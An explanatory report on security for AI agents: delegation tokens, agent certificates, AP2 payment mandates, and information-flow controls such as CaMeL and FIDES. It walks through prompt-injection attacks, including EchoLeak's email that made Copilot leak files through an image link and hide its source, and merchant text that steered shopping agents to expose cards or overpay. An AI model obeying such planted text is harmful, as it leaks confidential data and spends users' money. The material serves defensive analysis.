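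The NDSS presentation also gives a capacity of about 270 million agents for a Provider that splits its registers across seven groups of machines. Capacity grows with token lifetime because agents return to the Provider less often, but a longer lifetime also gives a hijacked agent more time to act.

### Agent Cards in A2A

SAGA assumes that everyone uses a Provider, while Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, works without one. In A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, its web address, the tasks it offers and the ways to log in. Other agents read the card and contact the agent directly at that address.

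A signature on the card covers these contents, but A2A's specification makes signing optional. An agent that accepts unsigned cards has to rely on where it found them. If it downloads the supplier's card from the supplier's own website over an encrypted connection, the connection shows that the card came from that site. A card that arrives by email, from a public catalogue or from another agent has no such proof of origin, so a thief could copy the real card, replace the web address with his own and pass it on.

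Signing an agent card helps only if the agent reading it requires a valid signature. A thief who changed the address on the supplier's card would invalidate its signature, but he could delete the signature and present the card as unsigned. He could also sign it with his own key under a company name one letter off from the real one. To detect that substitution, the bookkeeping agent would need to know beforehand which key or web domain belongs to the supplier. Even a genuine card is an agent's description of itself, so a valid signature on the claim "verifies bank details" is not evidence that the agent does so competently.

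Syros and colleagues criticised A2A in 2025 for having no way to set or enforce rules on who may contact an agent. Their 2026 version of SAGA incorporates A2A, protecting Agent Cards with signatures and carrying A2A messages inside SAGA's own secure connection.

### Delegating a single payment

Within a company, agents first need identities that do not depend on a person's login. Engineers call this workload identity, where a workload is any running program. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) gives each program a name, such as `spiffe://company.example/bookkeeping`, and a short-lived document to prove it. Software on the machine checks which program is requesting the document before issuing it, so the program does not need a password stored in a settings file. WIMSE, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, is developing ways to carry such identities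 through chains of services in different systems.

With its own identity, an agent can receive part of a person's authority. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your calendar" screens, does this with tokens from an authorization server. Suppose the finance manager delegates invoice work to the bookkeeping agent, which has to pass one payment of €4,800 to the payment agent. Each token consists of signed statements called claims:

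| Claim | Bookkeeping agent's token | Payment agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: on whose behalf? | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Actor: who is acting? | Bookkeeping agent | Payment agent, with the bookkeeping agent listed as the previous actor |
| Scope: to do what? | Read invoices; pay up to €20,000 per invoice to accounts on the approved list | Pay €4,800 for invoice 4711 to one account on the approved list |
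| Expiry | 17:00 today | Five minutes after issue |

The authorization server issues the second token. The bookkeeping agent presents its own token to the server and requests a narrower one for the payment agent. The server checks that the amount is within €20,000, that the account is on the list, and that the new token expires no later than the old one. It refuses any request that exceeds the original authority. Without this rule, an agent could gain rights by delegating to a helper and requesting broader rights for it.

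Here the forged invoice fails because the thief's account is not on the approved list. This works only if the finance manager fixed the list before the invoice arrived and the bookkeeping agent has no right to change it. If the list were the vendor file, which that agent could edit in the original example, the server would be checking the thief's account number against a file that already contained it. And if the first token's only restriction had been a limit of €20,000 per invoice, the server would have issued a narrow, short-lived, correctly signed token for paying the thief.

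The list of previous actors also has a limited role, because OAuth's token exchange rules make it informational only and base access decisions on the subject, the current actor and the other top-level claims. An auditor can see that the order passed through the bookkeeping agent, but the bank's software would not ordinarily refuse a payment for that reason.

Longer delegation chains are harder to handle. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login software, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats delegation from one agent to a second and then to a third as an open question. The server can compare each token with the one before it, but if the agents belong to different companies with different servers, those servers would have to agree on what a scope means.

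### Handing over the principal's own credential

Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, argues against shortcuts such as giving the agent the finance manager's password or login token and letting it pass this on. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the post, explains that a shared credential obscures who carried out an action. This matters especially for financial transactions and medical records, where the law may require identifying who acted.

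In the invoice case, the bank's records would show the finance manager logging in and paying a supplier, whether she, the bookkeeping agent or a thief with a copy of the credential had sent the order. The payment agent would also have all her rights, perhaps including access to the payroll, for as long as the credential lasted. To stop the agent, the company would have to lock her out too.

Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, which makes theft more damaging. Zhu (2026), in *The bearer token problem hidden inside your AI Agent strategy*, reports that attackers used stolen tokens of this kind to enter the Salesforce systems of more than 700 organisations without triggering any authentication alerts. Her employer, Obsidian Security, sells protection against such attacks. The attacks involved connections between business applications, but an agent that holds the same kind of token has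 the same weakness.

Fisher's post points to several existing remedies. DPoP ties a token to a key, so a thief needs both. Rich Authorization Requests can express detailed limits, such as the amount and account in the table, and Transaction Tokens carry the authorization along a chain of calls. Someone in the company still has to decide how much authority an agent should have and write the limits.

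Asking a person to approve each step is a poor substitute for good limits. Agents can produce so many requests that people approve them by reflex, as they do with repeated login prompts on their phones. Fisher describes an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and the system stops an agent that departs from it. The approved-account list works the same way, and is more robust than a prompt showing the thief's account number because the person seeing the prompt may have nothing to compare the number with.

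### Certificates that cover an agent's tools

An agent can keep its identity while its abilities change. Suppose a company approves a bookkeeping agent that can only read invoices and write payment orders, and a plug-in later gives it a tool for sending money. The agent's key and certificate are still valid, although the company never approved an agent with that tool.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes certificates that become unusable when this happens. Each certificate names the agent's model and includes a hash of its tool list, with the version, code hash and permissions of every tool. When the agent requests access, the verifier calculates the hash again from the current list and compares:

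```
hash(current tools) = hash in certificate    -> continue with other checks
hash(current tools) ≠ hash in certificate    -> deny access
```

A person or organisation then has to authorise the new set of tools. The hash excludes the agent's memory and conversation, because otherwise every message would invalidate the certificate.

Zhou also applies the narrowing rule to certificates. An agent can certify a subagent only for the same or less sensitive resources, the same or fewer models, and the same or a lower request rate. The permitted depth of further delegation must shrink at each step, so every chain ends. Agents cannot certify people or companies.

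Verifying a basic certificate takes 97 microseconds. Zhou's full framework also includes a log and a way to replay outputs. In tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents and real model calls, it added less than 0.02% to the running time. It detected all seven attacks that Zhou ran end to end and raised no false alarms. Zhou works for the company that developed the framework, designed the attacks alone and published the results as a preprint, so the results show that the framework has low overhead, but not how well it would work against an outsider trying to evade it.

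The hash covers the code of open-source tools but only the public description (name, version and request format) of closed ones. The operator of a closed payment tool could change what the tool does without changing its description, and the certificate would stay valid. The verifier also needs an accurate list of the current tools. An attacker who controls the harness that supplies the list can leave a new tool out.

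### When a correctly identified agent has read a false invoice

As in the original invoice case, all of these checks can succeed and the company can still lose its money because the bookkeeping agent has read a false number. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning one that uses its authority for someone who has none.

Narrow tokens limit how much a misled agent can do, short token lifetimes limit for how long, and individual identities let the company work out afterwards which agent to stop. Supporters of agent identities can argue that the checks were meant for these purposes, not for judging the invoice. An approved-account list would have prevented this particular loss, but a list only helps with values that someone can settle in advance. A company that uses an agent to find new suppliers cannot list every acceptable account beforehand. The system would then have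 to track which parts of an order came from an untrusted document, and an agent's signature on the order does not contain that information.

Valid certificates would not have stopped the malware in the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues. The certificates would have identified the peer that sent the command, but the receiving models could still have run it.

### Who watches the registry

If the Provider is dishonest, SAGA's protections can fail together. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom helped design SAGA, examined what an attacker could do after taking over parts of the system in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. A compromised Provider could register users without checking that they are real people, let an excluded agent through, or block a permitted one. It could also falsely confirm that it had shut down a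 rogue agent.

The owners' signatures limit what the Provider can forge, as long as a separate party certifies the owners' keys. SAGA's design calls for an external certificate authority, but in the version that Syros and colleagues tested in 2025, the authority ran as part of the Provider. An attacker who controlled both could certify a false key for an owner.

Laws and colleagues compare several defences. The most thorough replaces the Provider with a group of machines that must agree on every operation, even if some send false messages. Tolerating one such machine takes four in all, whereas tolerating one that merely crashes takes three. The machines exchange so many messages that the system handles only about 1% of SAGA's usual load for the most common requests.

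Monitoring reduces capacity far less, preserving about 95% of the normal level. The cloud operator records the requests that reach the Provider and checks them against the replies and the resulting database changes, so users have to trust the operator.

Users can also audit the Provider themselves, at about 85% of normal capacity. An auditor poses as an ordinary user and makes requests with known correct answers. For instance, it registers an agent, revokes it, and tries to contact it. If the Provider cheats on a share α of all requests and the auditor makes *m* checks per round, each of which is certain to notice cheating, the chance of catching it in one round is:

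```
1 - (1 - α)^m
```

Laws and colleagues use four checks every 15 seconds. Each round has a 34% chance of catching a Provider that cheats on 10% of requests, and the auditor takes about 44 seconds on average to catch it. If the Provider cheats on 1% of requests, the average rises to more than six minutes.

The formula assumes that the Provider treats the auditor like every other user. An attacker who wants to rob one company can cheat on that company's requests alone, rather than on 1% of all requests, and audits by other users will find nothing. The company would have to run audits from its own accounts, and even then the attacker could interfere with only its real payment agent and leave newly registered test agents alone.

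It may be more practical to reserve the high-overhead group of machines for the most sensitive agents and use monitoring or less for the others. Laws and colleagues measured delays as low as twice SAGA's usual delay for this mixed arrangement. None of these defences stops a compromised Provider from reading the personal data it holds, because they check how it handles requests, not what it reads.

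### The people behind the agents

Agent identities can often be traced to people. In SAGA, an agent's identifier contains its owner's email address, and the agent presents a certificate for that identifier whenever it contacts another agent. SAGA's Provider doesn't see the messages, but it learns which agents request access to which others.

This is hardly a drawback for a company that pays invoices, since its suppliers already know who it is. But a private person may use one agent to ask clinics about an illness and another to look for a new job. If both agents carry her email address, the clinics and employers can link the enquiries to her, and the Provider has a list of all of them. A thief who copies the register has that list too, and replacing the compromised machine does not get the data back.

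One answer is to prove only what the recipient needs to know. Zhou's enhanced certificates use BBS+ signatures, which let an agent prove that its certificate is valid and meets a condition, such as having a certain permission, without showing the rest. Zhou developed this mainly so that companies could hide their tool lists from competitors. Verifying the enhanced version, which also includes a private check of the model's output, takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 140 times as long as the basic version but still negligible beside a model call that takes several seconds.

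The same technique could hide an owner's name, and a registry could give the owner a different pseudonym for each recipient. But a victim of fraud by an agent will want to know who owns it, so someone has to be able to connect the pseudonym to a person. That party could misuse the connection, have it stolen, or be forced to give it to a government. SAGA's Provider both keeps the register of real names and approves contacts. Separating these roles would at least prevent a single break-in from revealing both a person's name and all her agent's contacts.

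### Standards in progress

NIST is working on guidance for organisations that want to give agents identities. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST mostly asks questions, such as how an organisation might identify an agent and what information the identity must include. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST also asked whether an identity should last or belong to a single task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke credentials.

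Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the proposed project includes recording the provenance of user prompts and data sources, so that a system can consider it when deciding what an agent may do. In the invoice example, the payment service could then detect that the account number came from an email. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, NIST also asked about auditing and about controls against prompt injection, and took comments until 2 April.

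The paper drew more than 600 responses. NIST's own account of them was the subject of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session scheduled for 10 November. In January, NIST had also issued a separate request for information about securing AI agent systems. In response, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, described a gap between what people and agents expect of identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

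Responses to the concept paper also shaped *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a 27 October post by Booth and three colleagues. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the post's ten principles. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes are higher. Organisations should separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot change.

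Booth and colleagues treat the confused deputy as a problem that no single measure solves, so they combine delegation, minimal rights, separate policies, and access decisions that follow fixed rules instead of a model's judgment. They concede that current standards and products don't fully meet all ten principles. NIST plans demonstrations with commercial products, followed by a practice guide with example systems, so no test results yet show how well the combination works.

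The February plan also leaves out access for external agents from untrusted sources, although NIST may add it later. The eventual guide could therefore cover a company's own three agents but not an unknown agent that claims to represent a supplier and asks to update the supplier's bank details.

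## Signed purchase authority: the Agent Payments Protocol

The finance manager's delegation token limited how much an agent could pay and to whom. A shopper who sends an agent to buy shoes needs similar limits. The shop and the card company, which haven't dealt with her agent before, need proof that she set them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this proof through signed documents called mandates.

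Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop it further. AP2 first supported payments that a merchant collects, such as card payments. Bank transfers like the one in the invoice example are on its roadmap.

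### What the mandates contain and who signs them

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order, and the merchant sells them. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases a payment token. The merchant's payment processor handles the charge. The fifth role is the trusted surface, a screen that shows the user what she is about to authorise and obtains her consent. It must run on code that does not use a language model, because the specification assumes that prompt injection cannot be prevented and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

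The Agent Payments Protocol has two types of mandate. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The credential provider, the card network and the payment processor check the payment mandate, which covers the payment. Each type can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one finished order. An open mandate lists conditions for an order that does not exist yet, and includes the shopping agent's public key so that no other agent can use the mandate.

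The merchant signs the finished order, including its items and price. Both closed mandates contain a hash of this signed order. If a thief attached a stolen payment mandate to a different order, the mismatched hashes would reveal the substitution.

| Document | User approves the order on screen | Agent buys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Finished order | Merchant signs | Merchant signs |
| Open mandates | Not needed | User signs through the trusted surface |
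| Closed mandates | User signs through the trusted surface | Shopping agent signs |
| Receipts | Merchant and payment processor sign | Merchant and payment processor sign |

AP2 lets the trusted surface sign for the user with either a credential that an outside issuer gave the user or a key belonging to the company that provides the agent. A signature made with the company's key proves only that the company claims to have obtained the user's consent, so merchants and wallets have to decide which of these companies to trust.

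### Approving an order or its conditions

When the user is present, the agent assembles a cart, gets the signed order from the merchant and chooses a payment method. The trusted surface shows the user the order and the payment, and she approves both, such as with a fingerprint. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token. The merchant then receives the token and the checkout mandate, compares the mandate with the order it signed, and starts the payment. AP2's designers concede that an ordinary web checkout can often replace this procedure, since the user approves the final order herself.

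AP2 adds steps when the user is absent. The agent writes the conditions, and she approves them on the trusted surface before leaving. When the agent finds a matching order, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the credential provider check the order and the payment against her conditions. If either cannot tell whether a condition is met, it can return an error that brings her back to approve the order herself.

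### One pair of shoes, with a $200 limit

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a complete example of a purchase in the user's absence. With the codes translated into words and the times into UTC, the mandates look like this:

```
OPEN CHECKOUT MANDATE
  item         SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold, women's 9
  quantity     1
  merchant     Demo Merchant
  agent key    the shopping agent's public key
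  valid        28 April 2026, 02:12:37 to 03:12:37

OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE
  amount       $0 to $200
  payee        Demo Merchant
  reference    hash of the open checkout mandate
  agent key    the same key
  valid        the same hour

CLOSED CHECKOUT MANDATE
  order        1 pair, $199, 30-day returns, signed by merchant
  order hash   NivWhuqf...

CLOSED PAYMENT MANDATE
  order hash   NivWhuqf...
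  amount       $199
  payee        Demo Merchant
  card         ending in 4242
```

The agent signs both closed mandates within 19 seconds of the user's approval. The merchant checks the signatures, recalculates the hash of its order, and compares the items with the open checkout mandate. The credential provider checks the signatures, the amount and the payee. Recipients must treat any condition their software does not recognise as failed. The core specification defines no mandate check for the card issuer, which approves or declines the charge as usual and can ask the user for further confirmation.

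The following changes to the purchase show how far these checks reach:

| What happens | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shop charges $215 | Refused | The limit is $200 |
| The agent orders two pairs at $99 each | Refused | The mandate allows one pair |
| The agent signs at 03:20 | Refused | The open mandates have expired |
| Another agent copies the open mandates | Refused | It does not have the matching private key |
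| Someone changes the order after the merchant signs it | Refused | The signature and the hash no longer match |
| The shop raises the price from $150 to $199 | Accepted | The price is still under the limit |
| The shop removes the right of return | Accepted | AP2 defines no condition for return terms |
| The user wanted size 8 but the agent wrote 9 | Accepted | She approved size 9 |
| The shoes are counterfeit | Accepted | The mandates identify a catalogue entry and cannot establish what is in the box |

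Some of the refusals depend on the merchant to check its own order against the list of permitted items. The credential provider needs only the hash of the order. This protects the user's privacy, but it also lets a dishonest merchant add an unwanted pair of socks, keep the total under $200 and skip the comparison. The discrepancy would be discovered only if someone later opened a dispute and checked the checkout mandate again.

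A misled agent might also order the same shoes twice, at $199 each, under a single open mandate. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing the mandate unless the first attempt has been rejected, and suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it. Credential providers may refuse overlapping mandates, but the specification does not require them to. The $200 limit therefore applies to each payment, and total spending is limited only if someone tracks the payments.

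The documentation defines price limits in whole cents, so $200 is 20000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who confused cents with dollars would set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

### Three attacks that leave the signatures valid

The first published attacks on AP2 targeted version 0.1. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) argued that mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning behind it. It showed that planted text could change an agent's product rankings and leak user data. It tested only one task, buying basketball shoes, in ten trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

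Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They assumed that the user, the agent and the wallet are honest but that a merchant can write anything in its product descriptions. On the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default, three attacks had these success rates:

- **Looking up someone else's cards: 90%.** An instruction in a product description makes the agent ask the wallet for another user's payment methods. The wallet returns labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242". This lookup happens before there is a cart, so no mandate can cover it.
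- **Changing the cart: 56%.** Planted text makes the agent assemble a cart that differs from the listing the user saw, for instance through an extra item or a higher price. The merchant signs the altered cart, and all its signatures are valid.
- **Steering the choice: 73.3%.** The merchant adds a factual claim about stock or a product's lineage, and the agent picks a more expensive item. The cart matches the listing exactly.

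The third attack contains no command for a model to refuse. Suppose a shopper asks for running shoes under $200 and the agent finds pairs at $120 and $190. The merchant adds a note that the cheaper pair is an older version, and the agent buys the $190 pair. An honest shop might write the same note, and it might be true. The attack worked on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, but against one of the two models from other companies it succeeded only 1.2% of the time. A shopper has no easy way to check whether an agent's model can resist the attack.

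According to AP2's designers, the conditions limit the damage from such attacks even if an agent chooses badly. In the running-shoe example, the shopper overpays by $70 but cannot lose more than $200 on that payment. The mandate for the SuperShoe is stricter because it permits only one product, so the merchant cannot steer the agent towards another. Like the approved-account list, though, it only works if someone has made the choice in advance.

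Conditions only help if someone writes them. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases made when the user is present creates mandates without any conditions, while the sample for purchases made when the user is absent sets a price range and a list of payees. They tested the sample without conditions, so their percentages do not show how well tight conditions would work. When present, the user also has to approve the final order. She might notice an extra item, but she would have less reason to notice that a true listing had steered the agent to a more expensive shoe.

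Their proposed defence, A-VIP, mostly ignores the merchant's wording. It ties each wallet lookup to the session that requested it, so the agent cannot look up another user's wallet, and it compares every line of the cart with the displayed listing. In their tests, these two checks stopped the first two attacks without blocking any legitimate purchase. For the third attack, A-VIP can only ask the user to confirm spending she had not authorised. If she states a budget, this confirmation is unnecessary, but the agent may still choose the more expensive item within it.

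Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked for weaknesses across all of AP2 version 0.2, from key setup to record-keeping after a purchase. They listed 48 threats, rated eight as high risk in at least one of five ways of deploying the protocol, and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. They built their own deployment because no complete public one existed. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but the risk in a commercial service will depend on choices that AP2 leaves to the companies building it, such as which roles use language models and whether agents share tools.

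### A passkey check is weak evidence of intent

The user's approval often involves a passkey, a private key on her phone or computer that she unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. A passkey login can be good evidence that someone unlocked her device, but it does not record what she wanted to buy. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a stronger claim by Dominic Forrest of iProov, that a passkey alone cannot show whether a person or an agent gave the approval. He recommends checking for a live face, which an agent cannot supply. iProov has an interest in this argument because it offers such checks.

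AP2 improves on a simple login because the user signs a specific mandate, but the agent writes that mandate. If she asks for "the gold ones, my usual size" and the agent wrongly guesses size 9, she has to spot the error on the screen. A live face check would show that she was present when she approved the purchase, which is useful if someone stole her phone, but it would not help her notice the mistake.

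### Recognising the agent, and keeping the evidence

A merchant may also want to know whose agent is visiting its website. AP2 leaves that identification to the shopping protocol underneath it, because its mandates are meant to limit untrusted agents. A site that relies on the name an agent gives itself can be fooled as easily as Ash was by the false Chris. EMVCo, which manages the chip card specifications, may add ways to identify the agent in a card payment and to mark the payment as made by an agent.

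Mastercard developed another payment scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google. It creates a signed record of what a consumer authorised. The consumer, the merchant and the card issuer can all consult this record. According to Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, whereas Verifiable Intent standardises how that consent is represented and checked as evidence. Mastercard plans to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. Louck and colleagues consider it useful mainly for settling disputes after a sale, although a merchant could also use the record beforehand to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation.

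EMVCo's draft framework, open for comment until 30 September 2026, addresses purchases that continue over time. Suppose a user sets a total budget of $1,000 and her agent spends $600 through each of two wallets. Each wallet checks only its own payment, which is within the budget, so together they allow $1,200. EMVCo proposes "Intent Services", shared records that participants could consult and update before, during and after a purchase. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that Visa and Mastercard are also working with Ant International to make the different protocols work together.

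### Who pays for a valid purchase that nobody wanted

AP2's documentation leaves open who is accountable when an agent buys the wrong thing: the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer or the payment company. AP2 supplies evidence for disputes, but others, such as the card networks, set the rules for resolving them.

The evidence favours different parties depending on what went wrong. If the shop charged $215 or sent an order with extra socks, the mandates support the buyer. If the agent wrote size 9 and the buyer approved it, they support the merchant, who receives the checkout mandate partly for use in disputes. If a misleading product note steered the agent to a more expensive pair, the mandates show a purchase that met her conditions. To challenge the purchase, she would need a copy of the note and some evidence that it was false, and the mandates need not contain either.

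The law is unsettled too. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told the conference covered by Biometric Update that credit card regulations currently provide the protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. There is also law on acting for someone else, but it developed around human representatives such as estate agents. Rinearson welcomes the industry's work on evidence but expects long-term trust to require regulation. A fraud rule may do little for a buyer who authorised a purchase and regrets it. The simplest remedy for the buyer of the $199 shoes is the merchant's 30-day return policy, which the agent could have accepted or given up without asking her.

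## Tracking the origin of data inside an agent: EchoLeak, CaMeL and FIDES

A mandate or a delegation token limits what an agent may do, but it does not record which text led the agent to act. To record that, the software around the model has to track each piece of data as the agent uses it. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files, shows what can go wrong without such tracking.

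### An email that could leak a company's files

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract internal data from Copilot by sending an employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public register of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack in roughly these stages:

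1. The attacker sends an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. Microsoft's filter for such instructions misses them because they look like a request to the human recipient.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about her work. Copilot searches for relevant material and puts the attacker's email into its context window, the text a model reads before it answers, alongside internal documents.
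3. Copilot follows the instructions and includes the web address of an image in its answer, with confidential details written into the address.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker.

Two more safeguards failed in the last two stages. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in the notation the attacker used. The software loaded images only from approved domains, so the attacker routed the image request through an approved Microsoft service.

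The employee had to use Copilot but did not have to click anything. An earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, required the user to click a link, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). The EchoLeak email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer did not show where the instructions came from.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before it became public, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to steal data from a production system. The system was in commercial use, but the only known attack on it was a demonstration by the researchers who found the flaw.

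### Why the model had no way to tell

An agent's software usually sorts its conversation into messages from the developer, the user, the model and the tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software then joins these messages into a single string for the model to read. Markers in the string show where each message begins, and developers can train a model to give some messages more authority than others. This training makes the model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but does not guarantee that it won't.

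Reddy and Gujral suggest putting tags around text from outside sources and telling the model never to follow commands inside them. This has the same weakness, because the tags and the warning are only text, which the model may disregard. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft describe such defences as probabilistic. They propose having ordinary software outside the model decide whether to allow an action. This software can refuse the action however persuasive the email was.

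### How labels combine

The method is called information-flow control, and it starts by giving every piece of data an origin label. The simplest version has two trust levels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The order `T ⊑ U` means that trusted data may go anywhere untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the lowest label that is at least as restrictive as both. This operation is called a join and written `⊔`:

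```
T ⊔ T = T
T ⊔ U = U
U ⊔ U = U
```

A model's answer gets the join of the labels of everything the model read, because the software cannot determine which parts it used. One untrusted input therefore makes the whole answer untrusted.

Confidentiality labels work the same way, with public data below secret data. Labels can also name people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dora may read another:

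```
readers:   {Ana, Ben, Cem} ⊔ {Ben, Cem, Dora}  =  {Ben, Cem}
writers:   {Ana, Ben, Cem} ⊔ {Ben, Cem, Dora}  =  {Ana, Ben, Cem, Dora}
```

Only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both documents. If the same two groups had written the documents, any of the four people could have influenced the summary. A set of labels with such an order and a join for every pair is a join-semilattice, which most of the literature calls a lattice.

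Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted.
- Information may go out through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the information.

In the EchoLeak case, the email was untrusted and the internal files were secret, so Copilot's answer would have been both. The second rule would have blocked the image request, because the attacker was not among the permitted readers. But the check would have had to cover the answer itself, because EchoLeak sent its data out through a reply. Costa and colleagues check only tool calls in their main design and treat replies to the user as harmless, although they say the check can be extended.

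### The account number with a label

In the invoice example, a member of staff entered the supplier's real account in the company's records, so that number is trusted. The number in the email is untrusted. It stays untrusted when the mail-reading agent copies it into a record and when the bookkeeping agent puts it in a payment order. The payment software could then apply this rule:

```
account_in_records   ...9023   T
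account_in_email     ...4471   U

pay(account_in_email)                        refused

if account_in_email = account_in_records:
    pay(account_in_records)                  allowed
otherwise:
    hold the payment and phone the supplier
```

Even when the numbers match, the software uses the one from the company's records to make the payment, so the email affects only whether the payment goes ahead. The result of the comparison is technically untrusted too, so the company has to make an exception for this one yes-or-no answer. A forger could use the exception to trigger or delay a payment to the real supplier, but not to redirect it.

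The amount needs a similar check, for instance against the purchase order. The vendor file must also store a label with each entry, so that a forged number saved there stays untrusted.

### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a system called CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison had proposed two years earlier, with one model that can act but never reads untrusted data, and another that reads untrusted data but cannot act. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

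1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. From these alone, it writes a complete program in Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the results of tool calls in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs something from free text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it, and carries this over to any value computed from it.
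5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the security policies.

Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to pay the invoice for order 4711 if the account matches the company's records. The plan could look like this:

```
order   = get_purchase_order(4711)
record  = get_vendor(order.supplier)
email   = find_invoice_email(4711)
account = quarantined_model("Extract the account number", email)

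if account == record.account:
    pay(record.account, order.amount)
else:
    notify("finance manager", account)
```

Hidden text in the invoice might make the quarantined model return a false number or a paragraph of instructions. But the program has no line that uses that number to make a payment or carries out those instructions, and the invoice cannot add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan based only on trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned branches the program takes.

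This property alone would not protect the company from a careless plan. If the planning model had written `pay(account, order.amount)`, the program would have followed the plan exactly and paid the thief. To prevent that, someone has to write a policy requiring the account number in a payment to come from a trusted source.

CaMeL's guarantee also assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the interpreter has no relevant errors. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to CaMeL's use of Python, even in restricted form, and recommends a language designed for security instead. Python programs can change a variable's type while running or jump to other code after an error, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

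Planning in advance also makes more work for developers, who need to describe the format of every tool's results beforehand because the planning model has to write code that handles those results without having seen any.

### FIDES hides only what it has to

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, lets the model plan one step at a time and read trusted results as it goes. It works as follows:

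1. The user's request enters the conversation as trusted and public.
2. The model asks for a tool call. The software around the tool labels each field of the result, so an email's body can be untrusted while its date is trusted.
3. FIDES compares each label with that of the conversation. It shows the model any field that would leave the conversation's label unchanged. It stores the others in memory and shows the model only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0.body#`.
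4. The model can use these names in later tool calls. FIDES fills in the real values together with their labels, checks the policy, and then runs or refuses the call.
5. To learn something from hidden text, the model can send a question to a quarantined model. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join of everything that went into it.
6. The model can also open a variable. The conversation then takes on that variable's label, and FIDES refuses any later call that requires a trusted conversation.

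A policy can set different trust requirements for different parts of a tool call. For example, it might require the decision to send a message and the recipient to be trusted, but allow the text to come from a web search.

Some tasks require the planning model to know what a hidden text contains. For example, a user may ask the agent to look through three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and it records this restriction in the label. A policy can then let the planning model read the answer and still create the entry. A yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little for an instruction, whereas free text could contain one. The sender of an email can still cause a false yes, and the details of the meeting come from the email.

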